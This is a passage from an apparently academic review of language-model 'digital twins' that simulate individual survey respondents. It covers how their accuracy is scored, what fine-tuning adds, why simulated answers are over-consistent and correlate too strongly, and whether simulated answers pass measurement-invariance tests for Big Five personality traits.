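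But when Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the item-mean baseline, which involves no personalization, reached 92.6% of the retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. Twins could therefore score 88% while capturing very little about individuals.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reached the unfavourable verdict. It emphasized the correlation across people, which a simulation can't raise just by predicting each item's average answer. Most of the apparent conflict between the two tests comes from the choice of score. When scored the same way, they mostly agree, with a de-meaned $R^2$ of 5.3% for the favourable test and 4.4% for the unfavourable one.

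Wang and colleagues also found in the Twin-2K-500 experiments that the simulated twins often showed plausible average effects but contained very little information about which people gave higher or lower answers.

### Where a trait would show up

The person signal is a person's general answering level, averaged over questions as different as carbon taxes and pesticides. Someone who likes to pick high numbers has a high person signal whatever their personality, so recovering a third of the signal doesn't mean that twins recover a third of personality.

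Anna's extraversion is in the person-by-item column of the invented table. She agrees more than most people that she talks to strangers and less than most that she keeps quiet, so her person-by-item signal is +20 on the first statement and −30 on the second. A psychologist would flip the sign of the reversed statement and average the two, which puts Anna's stable extraversion 25 points above the mean. Her person signal of +10 cancels out because it raises her extraversion score on one statement and lowers it on the other. The person signal cancels out in the same way on any questionnaire with equal numbers of regular and reversed items.

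If most of the questions measure a trait in the same direction, however, part of the trait counts as person signal. Of the ten policies in Twin-2K-500, eight appeal more to the left and two to the right. Suppose someone on the left supports the eight by 20 points more than average and the two by 20 points less. This person's average deviation is +12 points, so 36% of the variance due to their political leaning counts as person signal ($12^2/20^2$) and 64% as person-by-item signal. If all ten policies had appealed to the left, all of that variance would have counted as person signal. The boundary between the two signals depends on how researchers word the questions, so neither signal corresponds to a trait.

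Traits are also only part of the person-by-item signal. The rest consists of stable quirks, such as a fear of pesticides unrelated to a person's other views. Ahn and colleagues don't estimate how large each part is, so the 10% could reflect either good or poor recovery of traits. If traits made up a tenth of the person-by-item signal on these questions, a twin that captured every trait perfectly and no quirks would recover 10%. If traits made up half of it, recovering 10% would mean the twins had missed most of the trait part.

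The result is even less informative about personality, because the personality questionnaires are all in the personas and so the 49 items include no scale for any Big Five trait. The result is strong evidence that twins miss most of people's stable reactions to particular questions, but it doesn't show whether they would predict a person's score on a trait scale accurately. Averaging over items reduces the influence of quirks, which may be why Park and colleagues' interview twins did much better on Big Five trait scores than on single items.

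Researchers could apply the decomposition to traits using existing data. Park and colleagues' participants answered 44 Big Five items twice. After flipping the reversed items, researchers could add a term for each person's average deviation on each trait's items, to separate the trait from the quirks. Measuring how well the twins recover that term would directly test whether they capture latent traits.

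### Missing information or unused information

The twins may recover so little because the personas lack the necessary information or because the model fails to use the information they contain. Ahn and colleagues write that comparing policy questions with the others can't show which explanation is right, but their other results suggest that both contribute.

The records used to build the personas contain considerably more information about people's answers than the twins' predictions reflect. Ahn and colleagues gave the demographic facts and most of the numerical answers in those records to ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small so that it can handle hundreds of predictors. They trained it on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its de-meaned $R^2$ was 15.35% in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the mega-study, compared with 5.28% and 4.44%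 for the twins.

As in the study of life satisfaction, the regression has an advantage because it is fitted to other participants' answers to each test question. Those answers can show, for example, whether people who score high on numeracy rate pesticides as less risky. Ahn and colleagues therefore use the regression as a reference point and don't treat the comparison as one on equal terms.

But 15.35% is far below the 61.2% that a perfect predictor of stable views would reach. The regression may miss complicated relationships or need more participants to find weak ones. Much of the information needed to predict people's views is probably also missing from the records. Someone's opinion of pesticides may come from a childhood on a farm or a news story they once read, and neither appears in a personality questionnaire or a numeracy test.

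An easy check would be to score the regression separately on the policy questions and on the 29 judgment items, where the twins recover almost nothing. If the regression also scored close to zero on the judgment items, missing information would be the more likely explanation for the twins' poor results there. If it did well, the records would contain useful information about those items, and the next step would be to give the language model other participants' records and answers to see whether it could learn the same relationships.

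## Models fine-tuned on people's interviews and answers

Almost all the twins so far used prompting rather than fine-tuning. Researchers sometimes confusingly call prompted twins "trained". For example, the abstract of *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* uses the word, although the paper's main twins only received participants' earlier answers in the prompt. Park and colleagues also used prompting for their 2024 interview simulations, which are sometimes described as fine-tuned. They added a fine-tuned model only when they revised the study.

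Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model how participants' backgrounds relate to their answers, which a longer persona can't do. For example, if participants described their childhoods and also answered a question about gun permits, the model can learn from them how a rural childhood relates to views on permits. With prompting alone, it has to infer this from its training text about such people.

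### What Park and colleagues trained

Changing all 27 billion weights of Qwen3.5-27B would be expensive, so Park and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Where the original model uses a weight matrix $W$, the tuned model uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $B$ has 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 160,000. Across the whole model, training adjusted 117 million numbers, equal to 0.43% of the model's size.

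Each training example used the same format as a test prompt, followed by the participant's real answers. The prompt contained one participant's interview and survey answers, except the answers to the questions being asked. Training made the model more likely to produce the real answers. The questions came from the GSS, the Big Five questionnaire, the economic games and the study's experiments.

The model's training data excluded the people it was tested on but included about 840 other participants' answers to every test question.

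### How much the training helped

The GSS results show what the model gains from other people's answers and what it gains from a detailed record of the person:

| GSS accuracy | Demographic facts only | Detailed record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | | 69.0% |
| Decision trees, trained on others' answers | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on others' answers | 62.2% | 75.2% |

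(The detailed record contains the interview and the survey answers, except that the decision trees, a conventional classifier, received no interview.)

The fine-tuned model's 75.2% is the best result in the study. It closes 79% of the gap between the score from giving everyone the most common answer and the score from participants' own retest, while prompted Opus 5.5 closes 67%. The tuned model is nearly as accurate as the retest on the 18 questions with unordered answers (85.7% vs. 86.0%), but further behind on the 80 with ordered answers (65.8% vs. 72.3%).

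These figures may slightly understate the tuned model's ability. It answered GSS questions in blocks of 30, so each record lacked those 30 answers, while Opus 5.5 answered at most four questions at a time. Asking five at a time raised the tuned model's accuracy to 75.6%.

Fine-tuning on other people's answers helps little if the model lacks a detailed record of the person it simulates. Given only demographic facts, the fine-tuned model does only 3 points better than giving everyone the most common answer. So most of the 6-point gain from fine-tuning with the full record probably comes from learning how people's records relate to their answers, not just from learning which answers are common.

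Fine-tuning raised Qwen's correlation on the Big Five from 0.71 to 0.84, about the same as prompted Opus 5.5 (0.86). Given only demographics, the fine-tuned model reached 0.68. These correlations are computed within each person, so most of the 0.68 must reflect the typical profile. The increase from 0.68 to 0.84 shows that the fine-tuned model uses the detailed record, but within-person correlations don't measure how well it ranks people on a trait such as extraversion. Since Opus 5.5 did about as well without fine-tuning, the training may mainly have compensated for a weaker model.

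The tuned model's answers also looked more like a real sample's. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, such as answers that vary too little between people, and calculated how much each method reduced them compared with the demographic twins. The median reduction was 69% for the tuned model with the full record, 53.5% for prompted Opus 5.5 with the same record and 28% for the model tuned on demographics. One of the eight distortions is exaggerating experimental effects, which the tuned model could reduce by learning from other participants' answers in the same experiments.

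In the economic games, by contrast, the tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error (0.24) was still smaller than that of the prompted twins (0.29) and that of predicting the sample mean (0.28).

This is possible because the mean is often a poor guess when people choose extremes. Suppose seven out of ten people send all their money to a partner and three send nothing. Predicting the mean, 70%, misses by 42 points on average, while predicting 100% for everyone misses by only 30. The tuned model similarly predicted that people would send 90% in the trust game, though they sent 68% on average. Its lower error therefore doesn't show whether it can tell generous people from selfish ones.

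If the records contain little information about how people play, we would also expect training to make the model give everyone a similar answer, because it can reduce its error only by learning which choices are common.

### Twins that got worse

Ahn and colleagues compared two other fine-tuned models with their untuned versions and found that fine-tuning made predictions about individuals worse in both cases. One was GPT-4.1, which the mega-study team had fine-tuned on participants' Twin-2K-500 answers and tested on the mega-study's new questions. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, which Toubia and colleagues had fine-tuned on 500 Twin-2K-500 participants and used to predict the other participants' answers.

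| | GPT-4.1, before | GPT-4.1, after | GPT-4.1-mini, before | GPT-4.1-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points of variance | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, on a 0–100 scale | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

As a share of the stable person-by-item signal, recovery fell from about 9% to 4% for GPT-4.1 and from 10% to 1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

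Fine-tuning also widened the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. The twins differed more from one another, but their differences matched those between the real people less well. A more human-like spread therefore doesn't show that the twins capture individuals better.

The tuned GPT-4.1 also got much worse at predicting averages, which suggests that the training did some general damage. *Funhouse Mirrors* reports that the model followed instructions less well and often changed the format of its answers, so the researchers had to rewrite their prompts. Fine-tuning that avoids this damage might still work for new questions.

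The training format may be part of the problem. Each example gave the model one participant's whole questionnaire with every answer masked, followed by the same questionnaire with the answers filled in. The model therefore had to produce the first answers with no information about the person, and could base later answers only on the earlier ones. In the test, it received a complete record and a new survey. The researchers chose this format to teach the model how a person's demographics, attitudes and behaviour fit together. That is close to teaching it about people instead of questions, but the model never practised the task it was tested on, unlike Park and colleagues' model, whose training examples matched its test prompts.

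The result for GPT-4.1-mini is harder to explain. The 500 training participants were "labeled", which suggests that the model trained on their answers to the test questions. If so, it should at least have learned the average answers, but its correlation with those averages fell to 0.29. Something seems to have gone wrong in this training, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. It does show that training on the test questions doesn't guarantee an improvement.

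### Socrates on old and new experiments

The clearest comparison of familiar and new questions comes from Socrates, which Kolluri and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the 210 studies in SocSci210 and holding out the other 40. They used supervised training to teach one version to give the answers that participants gave. They used preference training to teach the other to favour one of two differing answers to the same question, given by people with contrasting demographics.

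Ahn and colleagues scored both versions by their de-meaned $R^2$, which ignores how well a model predicts the average answer:

| | The 170 studies used in training | The 40 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised training | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference training | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The supervised version's score was 90% lower on the new studies than on the old ones, which corresponds to a drop in ordinary correlation from about 0.28 to 0.09. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on the new studies than on the old ones, so the drop wasn't simply because the new studies were harder to predict. On the new studies, preference training did about as well as no fine-tuning, and supervised training did worse than both.

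Comparing Socrates with GPT-4o-mini can't show precisely what the fine-tuning changed, because GPT-4o-mini is a different model from the one underlying Socrates. If the people scored on the 170 old studies were themselves in the training data, some of the 7.57% may come from memorizing their answers. The advantage of having trained on a question would then be smaller than it appears.

Fine-tuning did improve Socrates's predictions on new studies. According to Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Kolluri and colleagues found that their strongest model's predictions were 26% closer to the human distribution of answers than its base model's were. The model seems to have become better at predicting how answers to a new question are distributed, but not which people will give which answer.

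Ziaei found a similar pattern with World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. Models were trained on 15 questions and tested on six others. Each persona gave a person's age, sex, country, religion and general values in about 60 words. Supervised and preference training raised accuracy on the six new questions by 8 to 15 percentage points. The most accurate model, a version of the open model Tulu 3, rose from 49.7% to 57.9%.

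But giving everyone the most common answer to each question scores 52.6%, and using the most common answer in each person's country scores 63.2%. The tuned models scored between these two baselines, and their answers became less varied. The best model's answers had only half the spread of people's answers on average, and 11% for Nigeria. The higher accuracy may therefore come from predicting typical answers more often rather than from capturing individuals better.

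Fine-tuning increased the spread of GPT-4.1's answers but reduced the spread of answers in the World Values Survey test. Neither change came with better evidence about individuals.

Kim and Lee, whose study Ziaei summarizes, fine-tuned a model to predict missing GSS answers. It did well when the survey had asked a question in other years but not in the year the respondent took part. Given one person who held an opinion and one who didn't, it would rank them correctly 86% of the time. It did less well on questions the survey had never asked.

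### Centaur and choices across tasks

Researchers have also fine-tuned models on people's choices in experiments. The best known is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. It was trained on Psych-101, a dataset of over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice in an experiment from their earlier ones.

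Centaur looks like a promising starting point for twins, and the mega-study tested it by giving it a summary of each participant's record. These twins were more accurate than twins based on the original Llama model but less accurate than those based on GPT-4.1. The researchers point out that Centaur was trained on single questions, while the mega-study's surveys presented many together, and that it was never trained to use a persona.

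Centaur's training data, Psych-101, also doesn't link the same person's choices across experiments, so the model couldn't learn from it that someone who takes risks in one task tends to take them in another. Smaller models seem able to learn what Centaur did learn. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that models with three to eight billion weights matched Centaur after training on the same data, and that fine-tuning mattered roughly ten times as much as model size.

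In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data from 591 people who each did several of 12 tasks. Some tasks involved learning which of several options paid best, and others involved gambles, sorting objects into categories, or dividing money. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another, then tested it on new people.

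The table shows the results when the two tasks came from different categories. The scores measure how improbable the model considered people's actual choices, so lower is better:

| Task to predict | Centaur | Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 0.828 | 0.883 | 0.787 |
| Risk and delay | 0.802 | 0.735 | 0.720 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.875 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
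| Cooperation and fairness | 1.204 | 1.181 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur did best in all four categories, while Centaur did worse than the untuned model in three of them. However, most of Cross-Centaur's gains over the untuned model were small. On risk and delay, the typical probability it gave to the person's actual choice was 48.7%, compared with 48.0% for the untuned model. One reason is that the models also use the person's earlier choices in the task they are predicting, so the other task adds less information.

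Part of the gain must also come from training on how people in general behave in these 12 tasks. But Asano and colleagues found that the improvement depended on giving the model the right person's choices from the other task. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to use someone's behaviour in one situation to predict their behaviour in another. The evidence is limited to tasks on which the model had trained using other people's choices.

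### A known question or a known person

These results fit together if one distinguishes between learning about a question and learning about a person. Write $x$ for a person's record and $q$ for a question. When the training data include other people's answers to $q$, the model can learn a rule for that question alone:

$$\hat y = f_q(x)$$

For example, participants who describe leaving their church may tend to report little confidence in organized religion. A model that has learned this can predict Anna's answer from her interview without inferring anything broader about her. The model has no such rule for a question that no participant has answered, so it needs a general function $g(x, q)$ that predicts Anna's answer from her record. A model that had inferred her traits would have much of the information it needs to make that prediction.

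Park and colleagues trained separate decision trees for each GSS question, so nothing learned from one question could help with another. The trees still reached 72.6%. The fine-tuned Qwen model's 75.2% is therefore no evidence that it captured anything general about people, although it may have. It used one set of added weights for all the questions, which could have encouraged it to learn characteristics useful for many of them. But it also had 117 million adjustable numbers for roughly 190,000 survey and game answers, which is plenty of room to learn separate rules for each question.

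Familiar questions can't be the whole explanation, though. The mega-study's researchers trained a conventional classifier on up to 650 participants' answers to each of 106 outcomes, and the correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The prompted twins did about as well as this classifier did when trained on roughly 180 people. The mega-study's records often contain nothing close to the outcome being predicted, so even a well-trained model would probably have done much worse there than Park and colleagues' model did on the GSS.

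Before using a fine-tuned twin, it therefore helps to know whether its training included the question being asked. A company that runs the same survey every year could train a model on the people who answered it and predict the answers of those who didn't. The 75.2% figure doesn't show how well a twin would answer a question about a product that doesn't exist yet. Park and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data.

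### How to tell them apart

Researchers could separate the two kinds of learning by keeping a whole trait out of the training. Twin-2K-500 suits this well because it measures so many constructs. Suppose the trait is extraversion. The researchers would compare three versions of the same model:

- an untuned version
- a version fine-tuned on the other constructs, with every extraversion item removed from the questions and the records
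- a version fine-tuned on all the constructs, including extraversion

All three would then predict the extraversion scores of people outside the training data, from records without extraversion items. If the version never trained on extraversion did nearly as well as the one that was, fine-tuning would have taught the model something general about reading a person's record. If it did no better than the untuned version, fine-tuning would help by teaching the model rules for particular questions.

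The score should be the correlation across people, because the version trained on extraversion would otherwise score higher just by learning the average answers. The researchers should also swap twins among people with the same demographics, to check that the model has learned more than how age or sex relates to extraversion.

Leaving out only one construct would make the test too easy if the training still included closely related ones. A model trained on anxiety questions, for example, could probably predict depression by treating it as much the same thing. The researchers could remove one construct from the training, then also remove those most closely related to it, and then less closely related ones. As with removing similar items from a persona, a gradual loss of accuracy would suggest that the model uses traits, while a sudden loss would suggest that it uses separate rules.

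## Whether simulated answers measure the same traits

Most tests of survey twins score one answer at a time, which is where twins look weakest. Averaging ten answers about extraversion reduces the noise in both the twin's score and the real person's, so twins that agree weakly with people on single items can agree moderately on the trait.

### Adding up ten answers

Suppose a scale has $k$ items, with the reversed ones flipped and each rescaled to a variance of 1. Let $h$ be the average correlation between two different items in the people's answers, and $t$ the same average in the twins' answers. Let $c$ be the average correlation between a person's answer to one item and their twin's answer to the same or another item.

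The variance of the people's total score is the sum of $k$ item variances of 1 and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $h$, which comes to $k(1+(k-1)h)$. For the twins it is $k(1+(k-1)t)$. The covariance between the two totals has $k^2$ terms that average $c$. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation across people on the whole scale:

$$r = \frac{k^2c}{\sqrt{k(1+(k-1)h)\;k(1+(k-1)t)}} = \frac{kc}{\sqrt{(1+(k-1)h)(1+(k-1)t)}}$$

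With ten items, $c = 0.2$ and $h = t = 0.3$, the correlation is 2/3.7, or 0.54. If the twins answer more consistently than people do, with $t = 0.7$, it falls to about 0.38:

| Number of items | Twins as consistent as people ($t$ = 0.3) | Over-consistent twins ($t$ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.44 |

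The over-consistent twins gain less from averaging because their answers contain little noise to cancel. If their single answers still agree no better with people's, their underlying estimate of each person must be worse. The last row, which equals $c/\sqrt{ht}$, shows how good that estimate is without noise.

Consistency is therefore not a fault in itself. If a model's answers became more consistent because they were less noisy, $c$ would also rise and the trait scores would improve.

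The Big Five scores of the interview twins built by Park and colleagues correlate 0.56 with participants' own across people. The twins' answers within a scale agree with each other more closely than participants' do (Cronbach's alpha is 0.92 for the twins and 0.84 for participants). If all items on a scale correlate equally, alpha is $kh/(1+(k-1)h)$ for participants, with $t$ replacing $h$ for the twins. On scales of about nine items, this gives $t = 0.56$ and $h = 0.37$, and the score correlation of 0.56 then implies that $c$ is about 0.29. With the same $c$, twins whose answers were only as consistent as participants' would have reached a correlation of 0.66.

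### From inconsistent to over-consistent answers

Early models had nearly the opposite problem. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (January 2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate 1,000 people from a BBC personality survey, answering a Big Five questionnaire and eight related scales. The personas contained mostly demographic facts, and the models answered each item in a separate request.

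Psychologists usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. GPT-3.5 reached it on only 3 of the 13 scales and GPT-4 on 4. The simulated traits also correlated more strongly with one another than people's do, and Petrov and colleagues could not fit the standard five-factor model to GPT-4's answers. They concluded that the answers were poor signals of any underlying trait.

The sparse personas were part of the reason. When GPT-4 was instead given 150 short, generic character descriptions, every scale had an alpha of at least 0.70. A persona that lists only age, job and income gives a model little basis for answering eight extraversion items in the same direction.

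Newer twins with richer personas now answer too consistently within a scale, with an alpha of 0.92. Models also repeat their answers too often when asked the same question twice. *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, from a company that works on simulated respondents, compares nine recent models with people who answered some personality items twice. People gave the same answer 73% of the time, and seven of the models did so more often, up to 99% for Gemma 4.

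A model can repeat its answers and still contradict itself. Meta's Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time, but it agreed with both of two opposite statements, or disagreed with both, in 21% of cases. People did this in about 8% of cases.

Answers about different subjects are still too closely related. Park and colleagues measured this on GSS questions, which cover many topics and don't form a single scale:

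| | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two answers, ignoring sign | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variance on one component | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology, ignoring sign | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The component in the second row is the weighted sum of the answers that explains the most variance. It explains 43% of the variance for demographic twins, three times as much as for participants. Adding the interview and survey answers removes about 60% of the excess on all three measures, and fine-tuning reduces it further.

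Noise in people's answers explains part of the remaining gap, because it weakens the correlations in the human data. If participants' two-week correlation of 0.76 on ordered questions is a fair guide to their reliability, their answers would correlate about 0.16 on average without noise, which is still below the twins' 0.21.

Noise can also make twins look better than they are. Twins built from self-written paragraphs had the weakest correlations between answers, but they were also the least accurate about individuals.

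The same distortion makes it harder to tell related traits apart. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The questions form 12 subscales, such as vigour and dedication, both parts of work engagement. The models simulated 100 of the employees from 11 background facts about each.

A common check divides the average correlation between items from two different subscales by the average correlation between items within those subscales. A ratio above 0.85 means the two subscales hardly measure different things. In the human data, 33% of subscale pairs exceeded that limit. In the simulated data, 67% did on average, and only one of the 37 models did as well as the human data.

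This can mislead a researcher who uses the data to study how traits affect one another. In the human data, employees with a better attitude to change at work were more engaged, and engaged employees rated their own performance higher. The standardized indirect effect was 0.16 in the human data, but between 0.69 and 1.19 in the data from five of the models.

### Why a best guess exaggerates relationships

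Stereotypes in the training text could cause these exaggerated correlations, but so could making the best possible guesses from limited information. Suppose fear of flying and worry about money each correlate 0.6 with neuroticism and have nothing else in common. In people, the two then correlate 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. A model given only people's neuroticism scores makes its best guess about both from the same number, so its two sets of predictions correlate perfectly.

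To bring that correlation down to 0.36, the model would have to add random variation to its predictions. But this would make its predictions about individuals less accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual fear of flying would fall from 0.6 to 0.36.

This would explain why twins with richer personas exaggerate less. Demographic twins can differ only in what the model infers from their age, gender, race, ideology and party, so their attitudes line up with ideology. An interview adds reasons for someone's views on religion to differ from their views on taxes.

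A regression given the same information would show how much of the distortion is unavoidable. Its predictions would also correlate too strongly, and only distortion beyond that level would be due to the language model.

Simulated data can also reproduce the correlations between answers without any attempt to predict individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a Gaussian copula to the answers of the 163 employees whom the language models did not simulate. This statistical model generates random respondents with roughly the right distribution of answers and correlations between them. On a combined measure of similarity to the full human sample, the copula scored 0.82, the best language model 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 simulated employees 0.89. So simulated data can be as psychometrically similar to human data as the best language model's answers were, without containing any information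 about the people it stands for.

### Several respondents in one request

How researchers prompt the model can add further distortion. Some studies ask a model to answer for dozens of people in one request, so its answers for earlier people become part of the text it uses for later ones.

In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) had two models answer 19 questions for each of 2,000 people from 20 European countries, based on their profiles. Each request covered either one person or ten. In the human data, the absolute correlation between answers to two questions within a country averaged 0.19. In the simulated data, it averaged 0.36 for both models with one person per request. With ten, it rose to 0.46 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.60 for Llama 3.3.

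The order of the correlations from weakest to strongest stayed close to the human order, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. The distortion was therefore mostly in how strong the relationships were, rather than in which answers were related.

Robinson also showed that the earlier answers can cause such distortions. In one experiment, a model received nine people's body mass index (BMI) and daily minutes of sitting, then generated both numbers for a tenth person. The same nine BMIs and nine sitting times appeared in every request, but they were paired differently, so that people with higher BMIs sat more in some requests and less in others. Across many requests, changing the pairing moved the correlation between the two numbers in Qwen's new answers from 0.96 to −0.67, and in Llama's from 0.84 to −0.33.

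Hiding the earlier answers brought the correlations closer to the human ones but made the distribution of answers to each question less accurate. Neither request format is therefore better for a researcher who wants both.

This problem doesn't explain the excess correlations in Park and colleagues' twins, because each request covered one person and at most four questions. It is a greater risk for large simulated samples built from short profiles.

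A related problem could arise when a model answers a long questionnaire for one person in a single request, as in the Lithuanian study. Splitting the 68 questions into 12 requests changed the subscale scores considerably. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how well the models separated the subscales only when all the questions were in one request, so it is unclear whether splitting them up would help.

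### What it takes to measure the same trait

Even if twins and people have similar scores on an extraversion scale, the scores may not mean the same thing. Psychologists face this problem when they translate a questionnaire, and they use factor analysis to check for it. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying factors that would explain why some items correlate. In its basic form, person $p$'s answer to item $i$ is

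$$x_{pi} = \tau_i + \lambda_i\eta_p + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

where $\eta_p$ is the person's level of the trait and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is what the trait doesn't explain. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, which researchers usually set to the average of one group.

Measurement invariance means that these parts are the same in both groups. It comes in four grades, each of which adds a condition:

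| Grade | What must be the same for people and twins | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The general structure of the traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The unexplained variances as well | The spread and reliability of raw scores |

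Suppose twins and people group the ten extraversion items in the same way, but the item about parties has a loading of 0.4 for people and 0.9 for twins. The twins' extraversion scores then depend much more on that item. In a twin sample, extraverts might appear to drink more, but only because the scale is closer to a measure of party-going.

If the loadings match but the intercepts don't, twins might give higher answers to questions about parties than people who are equally extraverted. The twins' average score would then make them look more extraverted than the people.

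All four grades compare groups, so passing them says nothing about whether each twin resembles its own person.

High similarity between loadings can also arise by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. For work engagement, the models averaged 0.86, but shuffling the items at random still gave 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. For attitudes to change, the average was 0.77, compared with 0.73 by chance. Only the work performance questionnaire gave clear evidence of the human structure, at 0.83 compared with 0.37.

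Some simulated samples vary too little to test. The usual test for rating-scale answers needs people and simulated twins to use the same answer options. In European Social Survey data, all nine models in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* left out options that people had used. On one 11-point immigration question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used only five options.

In a study described in the benchmark paper, Shen and Han did run invariance tests on depression and anxiety questionnaires. The simulated answers were highly consistent but fitted the human factor structure poorly and failed the test of equal intercepts. Consistency within a scale is therefore weak evidence that the scale measures the intended trait.

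### Which information reveals the Big Five

Zhang and Ma ran the most detailed test of what a model needs to know about a person to recover their personality. Using the Twin-2K-500 dataset, they withheld people's answers to the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and had four models fill it in from seven kinds of persona, each with different information about the person.

The table shows the correlations across people for Gemma 4, the best of the four models, after correction for unreliability. Four of the personas also included the judgment tasks and questionnaires, sorted by how strongly they correlate with Big Five traits:

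| Persona | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment tasks only | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| With questionnaires below 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| With questionnaires below 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| With questionnaires above 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
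| With all questionnaires | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Across the four models, the corrected correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.86 when the models were given the full record, and from about 0 to 0.37 when they were given only demographic facts. The correction is based on how closely a scale's items agree in one sitting, so it doesn't remove the effect of a passing mood.

The few questionnaires most closely related to the Big Five worked about as well as the full record, but the judgment tasks revealed almost nothing about personality. In the other direction, survey twins with full personality records predict judgment tasks poorly. This suggests that the two kinds of data have little information in common.

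The best results depend partly on questionnaires that measure nearly the same thing. The full record contains a second conscientiousness scale, whose scores correlate 0.72 with participants' Big Five conscientiousness. A fair question is therefore how much better the twins do than the most closely related questionnaire in the record. These figures are not corrected for unreliability:

| Trait | Most closely related questionnaire | Its correlation with the trait, ignoring sign | Gemma 4 twins, full record |
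|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Closeness to others as equals | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Agreeableness | Closeness to others as equals | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Conscientiousness | Another conscientiousness scale | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Neuroticism | Depression | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Openness | Enjoyment of thinking | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The twins do better on every trait, so the model combines information from different parts of the record instead of copying one questionnaire. The advantage is largest for extraversion and agreeableness, where no single questionnaire comes close to measuring the trait. A regression on all the questionnaires would be a harder test, since it could combine them too.

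Personas without questionnaires closely related to the Big Five provide some of the best evidence that twins can infer a trait. When no remaining questionnaire correlated above 0.5 with the trait, Gemma's uncorrected correlations were still 0.60 for agreeableness, 0.62 for neuroticism and 0.58 for openness, so the model must have inferred these traits by combining weaker evidence.

For conscientiousness, by contrast, the corrected correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.58 when Zhang and Ma removed the closely related questionnaires, then barely changed when they also removed those that correlated between 0.3 and 0.5. The twins' success on this trait seems to depend heavily on the second conscientiousness scale.

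### The right groups with the wrong loadings

Zhang and Ma compared the structure of the answers using networks instead of standard factor analysis. Each item is a point, and a line connects two items if their answers still correlate after accounting for all the other items. Items that measure the same trait should form a cluster, and an item's loading is the total strength of its connections within that cluster. Zhang and Ma tested only the first two grades of invariance with this method. The twins' answers vary so little that tests of intercepts and unexplained variances would probably fail for that reason alone.

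The models often recovered the five traits. Of the 28 combinations of model and persona, 15 produced the same five clusters as the participants' answers with all items included. Most of the others did so after Zhang and Ma removed some items.

However, Gemma produced the five clusters with all seven personas, including the one with only demographic facts. With that persona, its trait scores for individuals were poor, with corrected correlations between 0.09 and 0.37. A model can learn from ordinary text that talkative people tend to be outgoing and apply this to any simulated person without correctly inferring who is outgoing.

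No combination had the same loadings as the participants. Loadings differed for more than half of the items, most often those on neuroticism and openness, and were usually stronger for the twins. Two people and their twins could therefore have the same openness scores for different reasons.

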